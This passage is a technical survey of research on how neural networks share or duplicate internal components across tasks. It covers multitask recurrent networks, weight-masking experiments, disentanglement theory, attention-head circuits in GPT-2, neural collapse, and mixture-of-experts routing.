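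The pattern of sharing related steps and separating unusual ones also appears in other settings. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analyses 20 networks trained on five choice tasks. Activity for four of the tasks largely overlapped, although choosing among three options needed an extra dimension. The fifth task required working memory because it presented its options one after another, and its activity was nearly at right angles to the rest. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) reports that monkeys switching between three related tasks used the same subspaces of neural activity for information that the tasks had in common.

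Where sharing occurs within a network can also vary. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained one network to control a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom. The rat had to jump over gaps, collect objects in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and touch a ball twice with 800 milliseconds between touches. The network received no input identifying the task, so it had to infer the task from its visual input.

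The network had a core module, which learned to predict future reward, and a policy module, which chose the movements. Core activity differed clearly between tasks. Policy activity overlapped more between tasks when they involved the same movement, particularly for fast features of the movement. This division makes sense because future reward depends on the task, while much of the control needed for running does not.

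Networks with a single policy layer encoded movements more similarly across tasks than networks with three. Merel and colleagues suggest that lower capacity forces a network to rely on a smaller, shared set of movement codes. Driscoll's much larger networks still shared attractors, which is compatible with this explanation because limited capacity can increase sharing without being its original cause.

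### Why sharing is easier to see in some networks

The clusters in Driscoll's networks were visible only when units could not have negative activity. Networks with tanh units had similar groups of tasks, but the groups did not line up with individual units. This is largely because two computations that might interfere need patterns of activity at right angles, and non-negative patterns can be at right angles only when no unit is active in both. With tanh units, positive and negative products can cancel, so the same units can take part in both patterns.

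Penalties on weights can produce a similar concentration. Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained networks to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of binary numbers. Under a penalty on absolute weight size, the networks became more specialised in their deeper layers. To test whether the specialised parts performed the calculations assigned to them, Shi and colleagues kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation and disabled the others. The remaining network still did that calculation well but did worse on the rest. They found similar results with logical rules, pictures of digits and a small transformer.

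The researchers then connected the parts in new ways without further training. In one arrangement, the addition part computed a + b and the multiplication part multiplied the result by a. In another, two parts computed a² and ab side by side and the addition part summed them. Both arrangements reproduced a(a + b), and with stronger penalties they matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy. The recombination also worked without a penalty, although the parts were then much larger. The researchers converted each intermediate result to binary before passing it on. The experiment therefore shows that the parts can work as building blocks, but not that the original network combined them in either way.

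The rules still affected one another during training. Shi's group increased one rule's weight in the objective fivefold and measured accuracy on all five rules. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) raised accuracy on every rule. Emphasising a² or b² raised accuracy on that rule but lowered the average on the others. Emphasising a + b lowered both accuracy on that rule and the average on the others. These changes did not match a simple transfer of network weights from the other rules to the favoured one.

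Most of these methods start by looking at where activity or important weights are. Hazelden instead maps how small disturbances spread. If the matrix J_t describes how a small change in activity at step t alters activity at step t+1, then the effect of a change at step s on a later step t is

P(t,s) = J_{t−1} J_{t−2} … J_s

When two tasks have similar maps P, the network responds to disturbances in similar ways during both. In a network trained on Driscoll's 15 tasks, these maps recovered much of the known pattern of reuse. Hazelden scored how well each measure picked out the pairs that share a computation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The disturbance maps scored 0.920, the covariance of activity 0.852, and a measure based on Driscoll's method 0.941. Shuffling the labels while preserving the task periods still gave about 0.81, which means that much of the score reflects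 which period a task is in.

The maps are more useful for showing when information travels. After training, only 1.7% of the response to disturbances was long-range in a task that required an immediate answer, compared with 35% in a memory task. Before training, almost none was long-range in either task. The maps also show that two category-matching tasks could amplify disturbances by nearly the same amounts but in substantially different directions, a difference that simpler measures miss. Tasks of this kind shared fixed points in Driscoll's analysis, so sharing a fixed point does not guarantee that the network behaves the same way around it.

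Tasks with similar maps tended to have similar gradients, but this relationship added nothing distinctive once Hazelden accounted for the variance of activity in each task. He therefore does not claim that the maps predict which tasks will help or interfere with each other in further training.

### When tasks determine a common code

The experiments above find shared parts by inspecting trained networks. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that any network that performs certain tasks optimally must contain a common code.

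Suppose an object has D hidden variables, such as size and brightness, which form a list of numbers x. The network repeatedly receives noisy observations of x after a fixed transformation that may scramble the variables but loses no information. It must answer N yes-or-no questions at once. Question i is whether cᵢ·x exceeds a threshold bᵢ, where cᵢ is a direction in the space of hidden variables. An optimal network outputs the correct probability of "yes" for each question, given its observations so far.

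Let μ be the average of the t observations after undoing the transformation, which is the best estimate of x. If the noise has standard deviation σ and each cᵢ has length 1, the correct probability is approximately

pᵢ = Φ((cᵢ·μ − bᵢ) √t / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This can be turned around:

cᵢ·μ = bᵢ + (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)

Each probability therefore reveals how far μ is from one boundary. With enough boundaries in different directions, the distances determine μ completely.

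For example, with two variables, σ = 0.2 and four observations, σ/√t = 0.1. The first question is whether x₁ is positive, and the second is whether x₂ is. If the correct probabilities are 97.7% and 15.9%, then Φ⁻¹ gives 2 and −1, so μ must be (0.2, −0.1). This also determines the answer to a third question, whether x₁ + x₂ is positive, which has a probability of about 76%. The network needs no further information to answer this or any other question about the same variables.

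The theorem requires at least as many tasks as variables (N ≥ D), boundaries whose directions span all D dimensions, and some noise. Without noise, the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1, so they show which side of each boundary the object is on but not how far away it is. If the output function is close to a sigmoid, a linear readout can approximately recover μ from the network's internal state. For random boundaries, the theorem also guarantees that the variables' directions are at right angles once N is much larger than D. If a network is not optimal but its errors are independent and average zero, the expected error in the encoded estimate shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

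Vafidis and colleagues tested this in recurrent networks and in transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. With two variables, they fitted a linear decoder to the activity for three quadrants of the space and tested it on the fourth. In recurrent networks, the median r² (the proportion of variance explained) was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when they fitted the decoder to all four quadrants. Performance was poor when there were fewer tasks than variables. In transformers, it became almost perfect as soon as there were as many tasks as variables, while recurrent networks improved more gradually when there were many variables. In transformers with at least as many tasks as variables, the directions for different variables were also nearly at right angles to each other, which is earlier than the theorem guarantees.

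The experiments also confirmed that noise matters. Recurrent networks trained without it did not form a two-dimensional attractor. With more noise, training on three tasks produced a code as general as training on 12 tasks with less noise, even though the extra noise made the networks less accurate on the training tasks.

The theorem is only about what a network encodes. A network with a separate memory for each question would also satisfy it, because μ could be calculated from all the memories together. The recurrent networks' dynamics are stronger evidence for a shared component. A network that answered 24 questions about two variables stored its running estimate on a two-dimensional sheet of fixed points. Around each fixed point, activity persisted in only two directions and decayed much faster in the rest. If the network had a separate memory for each question, we would expect 24 persistent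 directions.

Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks to predict ten random functions of the variables that determine each image, such as an object's shape and position. All ten tasks shared the first layers by design, so the study examined what those layers encoded. The multitask networks almost always did better than the best of ten single-task networks on four standard measures of how well a representation separates the variables.

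The scores improved further when each task had its own output layers than when all ten shared one output section. But Maziarka and colleagues could not establish that separating the variables made networks perform better, because the results varied between datasets. The scores may also miss some well-organised codes. In Vafidis's networks, the two variables had separate directions even though individual units responded to both. Vafidis and colleagues warn that scores designed to detect one variable per unit can miss this separation.

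### Attention heads in a language model

Language models don't have separate channels or a list of designed steps, so researchers have to work out what two tasks have in common. Merullo and colleagues compared how GPT-2 Medium names the recipient of a gift and how it recalls the colour of an object. Their comparison is still a useful early example because it traces the procedure through individual attention heads.

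In the gift task, a text introduces Matthew and Robert and then says that Robert gave a ring to someone. The model should continue with "Matthew". Some attention heads detect that "Robert" has appeared twice. Inhibition heads use this signal to steer later heads away from Robert, and mover heads copy the name that remains. In the colour task, a list of three coloured objects is followed by a question about one of them. Many of the same early heads detect that the object's name has appeared twice. Three content-gatherer heads then pass on which object the question is about, and mostly the same mover heads copy a colour.

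The two tasks therefore differ mainly in the middle of the procedure. The gift task uses three inhibition heads and one negative mover head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. The colour task relies on the content gatherers instead. To confirm their role, Merullo's group stopped these heads from attending to the question at the point where the model had to answer. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by choosing randomly among three colours. When the group did the same to randomly chosen heads from those layers, accuracy was 49.9%.

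The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they attended to all the colours and gave no useful signal about which to avoid. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%. No correct answer became wrong.

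These accuracy figures are weaker evidence for a shared procedure than they appear, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend. The negative mover head also acts directly on the output, so its contribution reveals little about whether the other heads work together as before. The mover heads' response is more informative. As expected from the gift task, they attended less to the wrong colours after the change, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

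Li and Subramani later found that such overlaps can include parts every task needs. This finding casts more doubt on the count of 25 common heads than on this link between inhibition and mover heads.

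## Why do some networks learn the same operation twice?

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. One adder would have been enough for both, but the networks mostly used different weights for the two sums.

### Finding the weights a function needs

To learn the on-off mask for one sum, the researchers gave every weight in the frozen network a probability of staying on, starting at 0.9. They repeatedly drew an on-off setting for each weight, ran the network on examples of that sum alone, and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent to reduce both the error on the sum and a penalty for keeping weights. They then kept the weights whose probability was above 0.5. The mask could not rescale weights, because rescaling might have changed what the network computes.

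Inverting the mask removes exactly the weights it had kept. If the other sum still works, it can do without them.

The researchers looked for specialisation, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function.

To test specialising, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. They used the double-addition test to check for reuse. They ran both tests on feedforward networks, which pass activity through their layers once, and on LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they store.

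| Operations and network | Accuracy on the second after removing the first's weights | Accuracy on the first after removing the second's weights |
|---|---|---|
| a + b and c + d, feedforward | 94% | 92% |
| a + b and c + d, LSTM, both pairs at once | 100% | 99% |
| a + b and c + d, LSTM, one pair at a time | 96% | 99% |
| Addition and multiplication, feedforward | 69% | 20% |
| Addition and multiplication, LSTM | 6% | 1% |

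The two identical operations were therefore much easier to separate than the two different ones. Addition and multiplication specialised somewhat in the hidden layers, but they shared many weights near the input and output.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect sharing. In a trained feedforward network, they copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so both pairs reached the hidden layers in the same code. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers. One adder can therefore compute both sums in this architecture, but ordinary training did not produce that solution.

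Some of the separation in the table comes from the design, because the two pairs use different input and output units. When the researchers removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers only, accuracy on the other sum fell to 62–63% in feedforward networks. It stayed at 97–99% in LSTMs that received both pairs at once, so the evidence for two separate adders is much stronger in those LSTMs.

In another variant, the researchers again removed one sum's hidden weights but kept every input and output weight. Both sums still worked about 90% of the time, even the one whose hidden weights were missing. The researchers suggest that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks that can each solve the problem. A mask identifies one sufficient set of weights, which may be only part of what the intact network uses, so the network may have learned the operation more than twice.

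### Scrambled digits, commands and image classes

In a second test of reuse, Csordás's group trained a network on 11 versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. A new first layer can undo the scrambling, so the network could in principle reuse all its later layers. The group retrained the first layer for every version and froze the later weights that earlier versions had used. While enough free weights remained, each new version shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier ones. Sharing rose once the free weights ran out, beginning with the small output layer. It also rose in the later layers when the group started each new mask with a strong bias toward old weights.

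The third test used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions. The researchers trained networks on the full range of commands, then fitted a mask to a subset in which "jump" appeared only on its own. Other verbs still appeared in combinations, so the subset contained the rules for combining commands. If the networks had applied those rules to every verb, they should still have handled "jump twice" after masking, but their accuracy on such combinations dropped sharply. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump action, which suggests that the network had learned separate patterns for when to output a jump.

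Image classifiers also had weights that mattered mainly for one class. The researchers fitted masks to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, leaving out one class each time. In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, while accuracy on the other classes changed little. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network often misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. These figures may overstate how many weights only one class needs. If the data contain no airplanes, any activity in the airplane output is an error, so fitting the mask favors removing weights that support that output.

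### Does location matter more than similarity?

Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where a function's inputs and outputs are than on what the function does. Their two main tests support the narrower claim that location can outweigh similarity of function. One test used different operations on the same channels, and the other used identical operations on separate channels. Without a test of different operations on separate channels, it's hard to say how much each factor contributes.

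A similar effect appears in language models. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) made a duplicate of every English token, then wrote each training text using only the originals or only the duplicates. The two versions of English had the same grammar and meaning but no tokens in common.

With an even split, a model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings reached a perplexity of 26.1 in both versions. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model trained on just one version, with half as much text, reached 25.3. Adding the second version therefore slightly raised perplexity. Equivalent texts in the two versions also produced nearly unrelated weight updates, with a cosine similarity of 0.07.

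Sharing seemed to increase when one version dominated. With a 90/10 split, the similarity of the updates rose to 0.53. The rarer version reached a perplexity of 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on the same amount of that version alone. Splitting the data evenly among ten versions also lowered perplexity, to about 35.5 in each.

The order of training mattered even when the total amounts were equal. In one run with twice as much data, the first version made up 90% of the text for the first half of training and 10% for the second half. The final perplexities were 22.8 and 20.4, compared with 23.3 for both versions in an even mixture. Perhaps the first version forms components that the second can use, much as the first attractor draws in a second task in Turner and Barak's networks. The experiment didn't test this by removing components. Schäfer's group could not establish that imbalance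 had the same effect with English and French.

### When low overlap is misleading

Two masks for the same task can have little in common. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) learned masks over the connections between components in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit (a set of connections that can do a task by itself) for the gift task, then searched again with a penalty for choosing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and were both 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1%.

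Removing one part at a time can also mislead, because a part can look dispensable when others compensate for its loss. Chen's group found three connections that performed the gift task with 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five language models. The circuits differed depending on how common the copied tokens were, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in most of these conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. As a check, the researchers ran the same tests on small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

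Methods that look for the smallest sufficient explanation can also miss real duplicates. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy transformer that was forced to learn copying twice because the researchers randomly switched off attention layers during training. Their decomposition method missed many of the redundant parts. The penalty in the mask method creates a similar risk, which may be why Csordás's networks could still add after losing the weights that a mask had selected.

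These findings weaken any conclusion based on overlap alone. The double-addition result is more reliable because the researchers removed the weights for one sum and the network could still compute the other. In a test on image classes, their repeated searches also found similar masks, with an average IoU of 93%.

### Reconciling separate adders with shared attractors

Turner and Barak's networks also had separate channels for each task, but they shared attractors when only one task was active and only its output counted. The results may differ because the other group used masks to compare weights, while Turner and Barak studied attractors, which are a property of activity.

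Networks can have similar dynamics without having similar weights. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four kinds of task. As tasks became more complex or feature learning became stronger, the networks' dynamics became more alike while their weights became more different. These comparisons were between networks, so they don't show whether two tasks inside one network can share dynamics without sharing weights. Applying masks to Turner and Barak's networks would test that directly.

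Timing explains less of the disagreement. A network can't use the same adder for two sums at once, but Csordás's group accounted for this. Their feedforward networks processed one pair per pass, and one group of LSTMs received the pairs one after the other. Neither arrangement produced much sharing.

The scale of the starting weights could matter, since small weights favour shared paths in theory and in several experiments. Csordás's group didn't vary this scale in the addition tests, so their results don't rule this out. Turner and Barak found a similar number of unstable modes when they changed the initialisation to encourage feature learning, so sharing in their networks does not seem to depend on a particular starting scale.

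The kind of task is a more promising explanation. Turner and Barak's networks received a pulse and then had time to settle into an attractor, which removed most of the difference between the channels. The adding networks had to combine four digits into an exact answer, and the LSTMs had only three time steps for each sum. The adding networks therefore had little opportunity to erase the difference between the two input codes before adding.

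This fits the explanation Csordás and colleagues propose, that routing is difficult. To use one adder for both sums, a network must bring both pairs to it in the same code and send each result to the right output. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, and the researchers found that networks rarely learn to represent data the same way along different routes. Their copied weights solved this problem, and the network then shared its hidden layers.

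The neural race also supports this explanation. In Saxe and colleagues' routing task, each output group had to use signals from several input groups, which favored a common code. In double addition, each output uses only its own pair, so the network can use a separate code for each pair without penalty. If this explanation is right, training the network to send each sum to both outputs should increase sharing.

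### Reuse requires a common format

*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) gives a theory of when later tasks can reuse what a network has learned. The theory concerns an encoder, the part of a network that turns inputs into representations, after its original output layer is removed. The later tasks determine what the encoder must preserve. If those tasks are to identify an object's colour and whether it is a square, the encoder must keep blue squares apart from blue circles, but it can merge blue circles with blue triangles, because the correct answers are the same for both.

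Reuse can fail in two ways. The encoder may have merged inputs that a later task needs to separate, which is a failure of structural accessibility. Or it may have kept them apart but encoded them by different conventions, so that the same pattern of activity requires different answers depending on the input. This is a failure of coordinate consistency. An unrestricted decoder can adjust to a reversible convention that every input shares, but if the convention changes from input to input, there may be no single decoder that works for all of them.

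Good performance on the original task doesn't rule out either failure. In nine matched pairs of encoders trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, average performance on the original task differed by only 0.0036, while scores for reuse with few labelled examples differed by 0.1718. The encoders that did better on reuse had an extra training objective that preserved distinctions the later tasks needed. On another dataset, Shapes3D, all the encoders had perfect accuracy on the original task, but those with the extra objective did slightly worse on new rules. So the benefit depends on which tasks come later, and in these experiments it was clearest when labelled examples were scarce.

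To isolate the second failure, the researchers changed the coordinates of a frozen representation without losing information. Applying the same reversible change to every input barely affected the reuse score, which was 0.4099 compared with 0.4096. Dividing the inputs between two different changes lowered the score to 0.3449, using eight lowered it to 0.1836, and using a separate change for each input lowered it to 0.0154. Undoing the changes restored the original score. Inconsistent formats alone can therefore prevent a component from using information that is fully present.

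Transformers have a further routing problem when they need the same operation twice in a row. Csordás's group point out that a transformer can compute a·b + c·d by using one multiplier at two positions in parallel. For a·b·c, the second multiplication depends on the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

To answer a question such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model must look up Bob's mother and then her boss. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained small transformers on such questions about invented people, using 17 kinds of relation. The most compact solution would be one table of facts, used twice. Two copies of the table would need about twice as much storage as one, and memorising every answer separately would need about 17 times as much.

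Assuming that a transformer can store about two bits per parameter, the growth in capacity with model size best fitted the explanation that the models had learned two copies. Their errors on held-out questions also fitted this explanation. When the models wrote out the intermediate name, making it part of their input, the results fitted a single copy. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers' probes did not find the intermediate name inside the models that answered without writing it.

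But storing facts in the right layers is not enough for a model to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment that forced a model to store first facts in earlier layers and second facts in later ones, and the model still failed to combine them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty even when the prompt contained all the facts. Transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got only about 50% of simple two-step questions right when they had to answer directly, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

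Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested the format of the intermediate result more directly. A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts. Theirs still failed on almost all questions whose intermediate name had appeared in no two-step training example. They then passed that name to the second loop as a token embedding, the format in which names normally enter the model. When they trained the models to predict only the answer, two of three versions of this design became almost perfect. When they trained on every token, accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from failures in the second lookup, even though the model could still recall both facts.

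## What happens when labels, routing or penalties push categories apart?

Csordás's networks used different weights for two identical sums, although their objective didn't require it. Developers can also encourage separation by giving categories different labels, sending them to different experts or penalising similar activity. Networks often share components anyway, because they can meet many of these requirements while reusing the same parts.

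### Labels and neural collapse

A classifier's last hidden layer feeds a linear readout, which computes a score for each class. When training continues after the network labels every training example correctly, the layer's activations for each class often converge towards a single point, the class mean, and the class means settle into a regular arrangement, as far apart as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this pattern in 2020 and called it neural collapse.

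Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, track the shrinking with the quantity

NC₁ = (1/K) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

K is the number of classes, Σ_W measures how much examples vary around their own class mean, and Σ_B measures how much the class means vary around the overall mean. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like division. NC₁ falls towards 0 as the spread within each class shrinks relative to the distances between classes.

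A short calculation gives the arrangement of the class means. Subtract the overall mean from each class mean and scale the results to length 1, which gives K arrows, m₁ to m_K. In a fully collapsed network the arrows add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine, c. Therefore

0 = m₁ · (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K) = 1 + (K − 1)c

and c = −1/(K − 1). No other arrangement can push every pair further apart, because the average cosine between K arrows of length 1 can't be lower than this.

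With three classes the cosine is −1/2, so the arrows lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The classes are as far apart as they can be, but none has an axis to itself. On the horizontal axis, A is at 1 and both B and C are at −0.5. On the vertical axis, A is at 0, and B and C have different values. Tilting the axes doesn't change this, because any direction that is zero for both B and C is also zero for A.

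Now suppose the readout scores each class by taking the dot product of the activity and that class's arrow, and someone tries to remove class A by erasing the horizontal axis. Before the edit, the correct class wins by 1.5. After it, an example of A has zero activity and all three scores tie. The edit also affects class B. For an example of B, B's score still beats C's by 1.5, but its lead over A's is halved, from 1.5 to 0.75.

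This interference shrinks as the number of classes grows. The cosine between two arrows is about −0.11 with ten classes and −0.001 with 1,000, where the arrows are almost at right angles. Individual units may still respond to many classes, because the arrows don't have to line up with individual units. Neural collapse concerns only the last hidden layer, so it is compatible with the class-specific weights that Csordás and colleagues found in image classifiers.

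### Structure that the labels do not supply

Many proofs of neural collapse treat the last-layer activity for each example as free to take any value, so the result depends only on the labels, not the images. To test whether this holds in real networks, Yang and colleagues changed the labels of CIFAR-10 and left the images unchanged.

Researchers merged ten image classes into five pairs without regard to meaning: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to predict the five merged labels. Neural collapse occurred, and the network's representations formed five well-separated clusters in the expected arrangement. But each cluster contained two smaller ones matching the original classes.

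To measure how much of the original information remained, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to split each of the five groups in two. They trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten clusters and tested it on the ordinary ten-class task. It was more than 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The clustering didn't use the original labels, but the researchers set the number of clusters to two per group and matched the clusters to class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

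The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. They had formed early in training, when activity grouped by original class, before it began to move towards five points.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers randomly split each class into two labels, so there was no visible difference between, for example, the two groups of cats. Full collapse would put these two groups as far from each other as from trucks. Instead, the representations first formed ten clusters, and at the end of training the two halves of each class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

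When classes were merged into one category, similar classes were harder to separate than unrelated ones. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories, each containing five related classes. Bicycles and motorcycles became entangled, as did crabs and lobsters, but buses, pickup trucks and trains stayed apart from the bicycles and motorcycles. When the researchers formed the 20 categories at random, the classes within each category were much easier to separate.

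Which categories end up close together therefore depends heavily on how similar their inputs are, even when the labels favour a different grouping. A network can use the same detectors for two random halves of the cat class, even though their labels differ, but it probably needs different detectors for airplanes and dogs that share a label. The experiments support this account but do not prove it, because they measured distances between representations and did not remove any components.

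The finer structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional design, and its strength varied with the learning rate and weight decay. Researchers also disagree about whether neural collapse itself extends beyond the training examples. Hui and colleagues (2022) concluded that it does not, while Galanti and colleagues (2021) found that it also occurs on test examples and new classes.

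### What a load-balancing loss rewards

Labels act at the end of a network, whereas routing acts in the middle. In a mixture of experts, the experts replace the single MLP block in a layer. For a token with activity x, the router multiplies x by a table of weights to get one number per expert. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer's output is

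y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum covers only the k chosen experts.

Left alone, routers tend to send nearly everything to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give the common form as

L = n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. The loss is lowest when all experts get equal use. It contains no term for what the tokens are about.

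Suppose there are four experts, each token goes to one of them with certainty, and half the text is mathematics and half is law. Three ways of routing give these losses:

| Routing | Loss on mixed text | Loss on mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts for mathematics, two for law | 1 | 2 |
| Both subjects spread evenly over all four | 1 | 1 |
| Everything goes to one expert | 4 | 4 |

The loss is the same for specialist and generalist experts on mixed text. On a batch that contains only mathematics, it is lower for generalists, because experts that specialise in law go unused.

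This second case matters because developers often compute the loss over small batches of only a few documents, which reduces communication between processors. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give this as one reason to expect experts not to divide up the text by subject. The loss that spreads tokens among the experts can therefore discourage the specialisation many people expect from the architecture.

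Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, reach a similar conclusion from the router's mathematics. They write the activity for each token as h = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all the tokens and ξ is specific to one. Adding the same number to every expert's score doesn't change a softmax, so a router can balance its load by giving μ the same effect on every score. Its choice of experts then doesn't depend on what the tokens have in common, which includes the subject when the whole batch is mathematics.

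They found evidence of this in gpt-oss-20b, whose router increasingly suppressed the common direction in deeper layers. Trinity-Mini-Base, which balances its experts without an added loss, showed no such suppression. But the two models were also trained with different optimisers, and the tokens in Trinity-Mini-Base did not become more alike with depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

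### The standing committee

If experts specialised by subject, a model should use different ones for biology and law questions. In *The Illusion of Specialization* (January 2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues looked for this in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which have 64 routed experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. Their questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains.

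For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities and listed the experts with the highest averages. Each list had as many experts as the model uses per token, which is six for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and eight for the others. They then compared the lists from different domains using intersection over union, the measure Csordás and colleagues applied to masks.

The average overlap was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight experts that share seven score 0.78, so a typical pair of domains differed by one expert or none. Two lists of eight drawn at random from 64 experts would score about 0.07. Some pairs of domains overlapped less than average, and the lowest overlap in Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.53.

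The researchers also identified a "standing committee" of experts in each layer. To qualify, an expert had to be on the list for more than 80% of the domains. From those candidates, the researchers kept those with the best combinations of high average rank and stable rank. In the layers they present as representative, the committees had two to five members and received between 29.7% and 70.5% of the routing weight. The highest share went to four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where each member received about 36 times as much weight as the average non-member.

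In seven of OLMoE's 16 layers, the committee consisted of only one expert, which received between 14.5% and 21.5% of the weight. The rest was spread across many other experts.

To test whether the committees mattered, the researchers removed them from DeepSeek-V2-Lite one layer at a time and gave their weight to the remaining experts. The results on MMLU were:

| Layer without its committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
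|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The model clearly depended on these experts, but it is less clear what for. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. After the removal in layer 26, only about 5% of the answers the model still gave were correct. A model that had lost only its knowledge should do better than that, so the removal probably caused a more general malfunction.

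The researchers also acknowledge that they did not remove random experts, or equally active experts from outside the committee, as a matched control. Such a control matters because a part can be important to a task without being specific to it, as Li and Subramani's results on attention heads and MLP blocks show.

### How much of the overlap comes from the measurement?

By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions often end with the same few words, whatever their subject, and this alone could make the routing look similar. The committees also depended on the number of active experts. When the researchers changed OLMoE from eight active experts per token to six, only 39% of the original members remained. With four, 17% remained, and with 12 or 16, less than 30% did.

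A second dataset partly answers the objection. The researchers repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary web text in ten languages. Committees of one to four experts appeared again, with 12% to 66% of the routing weight in the reported layers. A small dominant group is therefore not just a product of multiple-choice questions. But this text was grouped by language instead of subject, so the test doesn't show how much of the overlap between subjects came from the way the questions ended.

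The router's design gives a reason to expect both effects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out that because a router is a linear map, two tokens with similar activity must get similar scores:

‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Here P is the router's table of weights, ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch any difference, and h₁ and h₂ are the activity for the two tokens. They prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. The converse doesn't hold, because the router may ignore a difference between two tokens. On this account, committee experts handle whatever the tokens have in common, which could be syntax or other routine processing.

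Their measurements also suggest that the end of a question is a poor place to look for specialized experts. In deeper layers, the model sometimes used nearly the same experts to process prompts on unrelated subjects, then different experts to generate the responses. Context also changed the routing of a single word. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sent "apple" to much the same experts in everyday text and in computer code, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

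### Specialists at a finer scale

Several studies find specialised experts, though their specialities are often narrower than "biology" or "law". *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as fine-grained task specialists, such as one in OLMoE that handles patent and legal citations. In its examples, experts in early layers process parts of words, those in middle layers syntax, those in deeper layers domain knowledge, and those in the last layers formatting.

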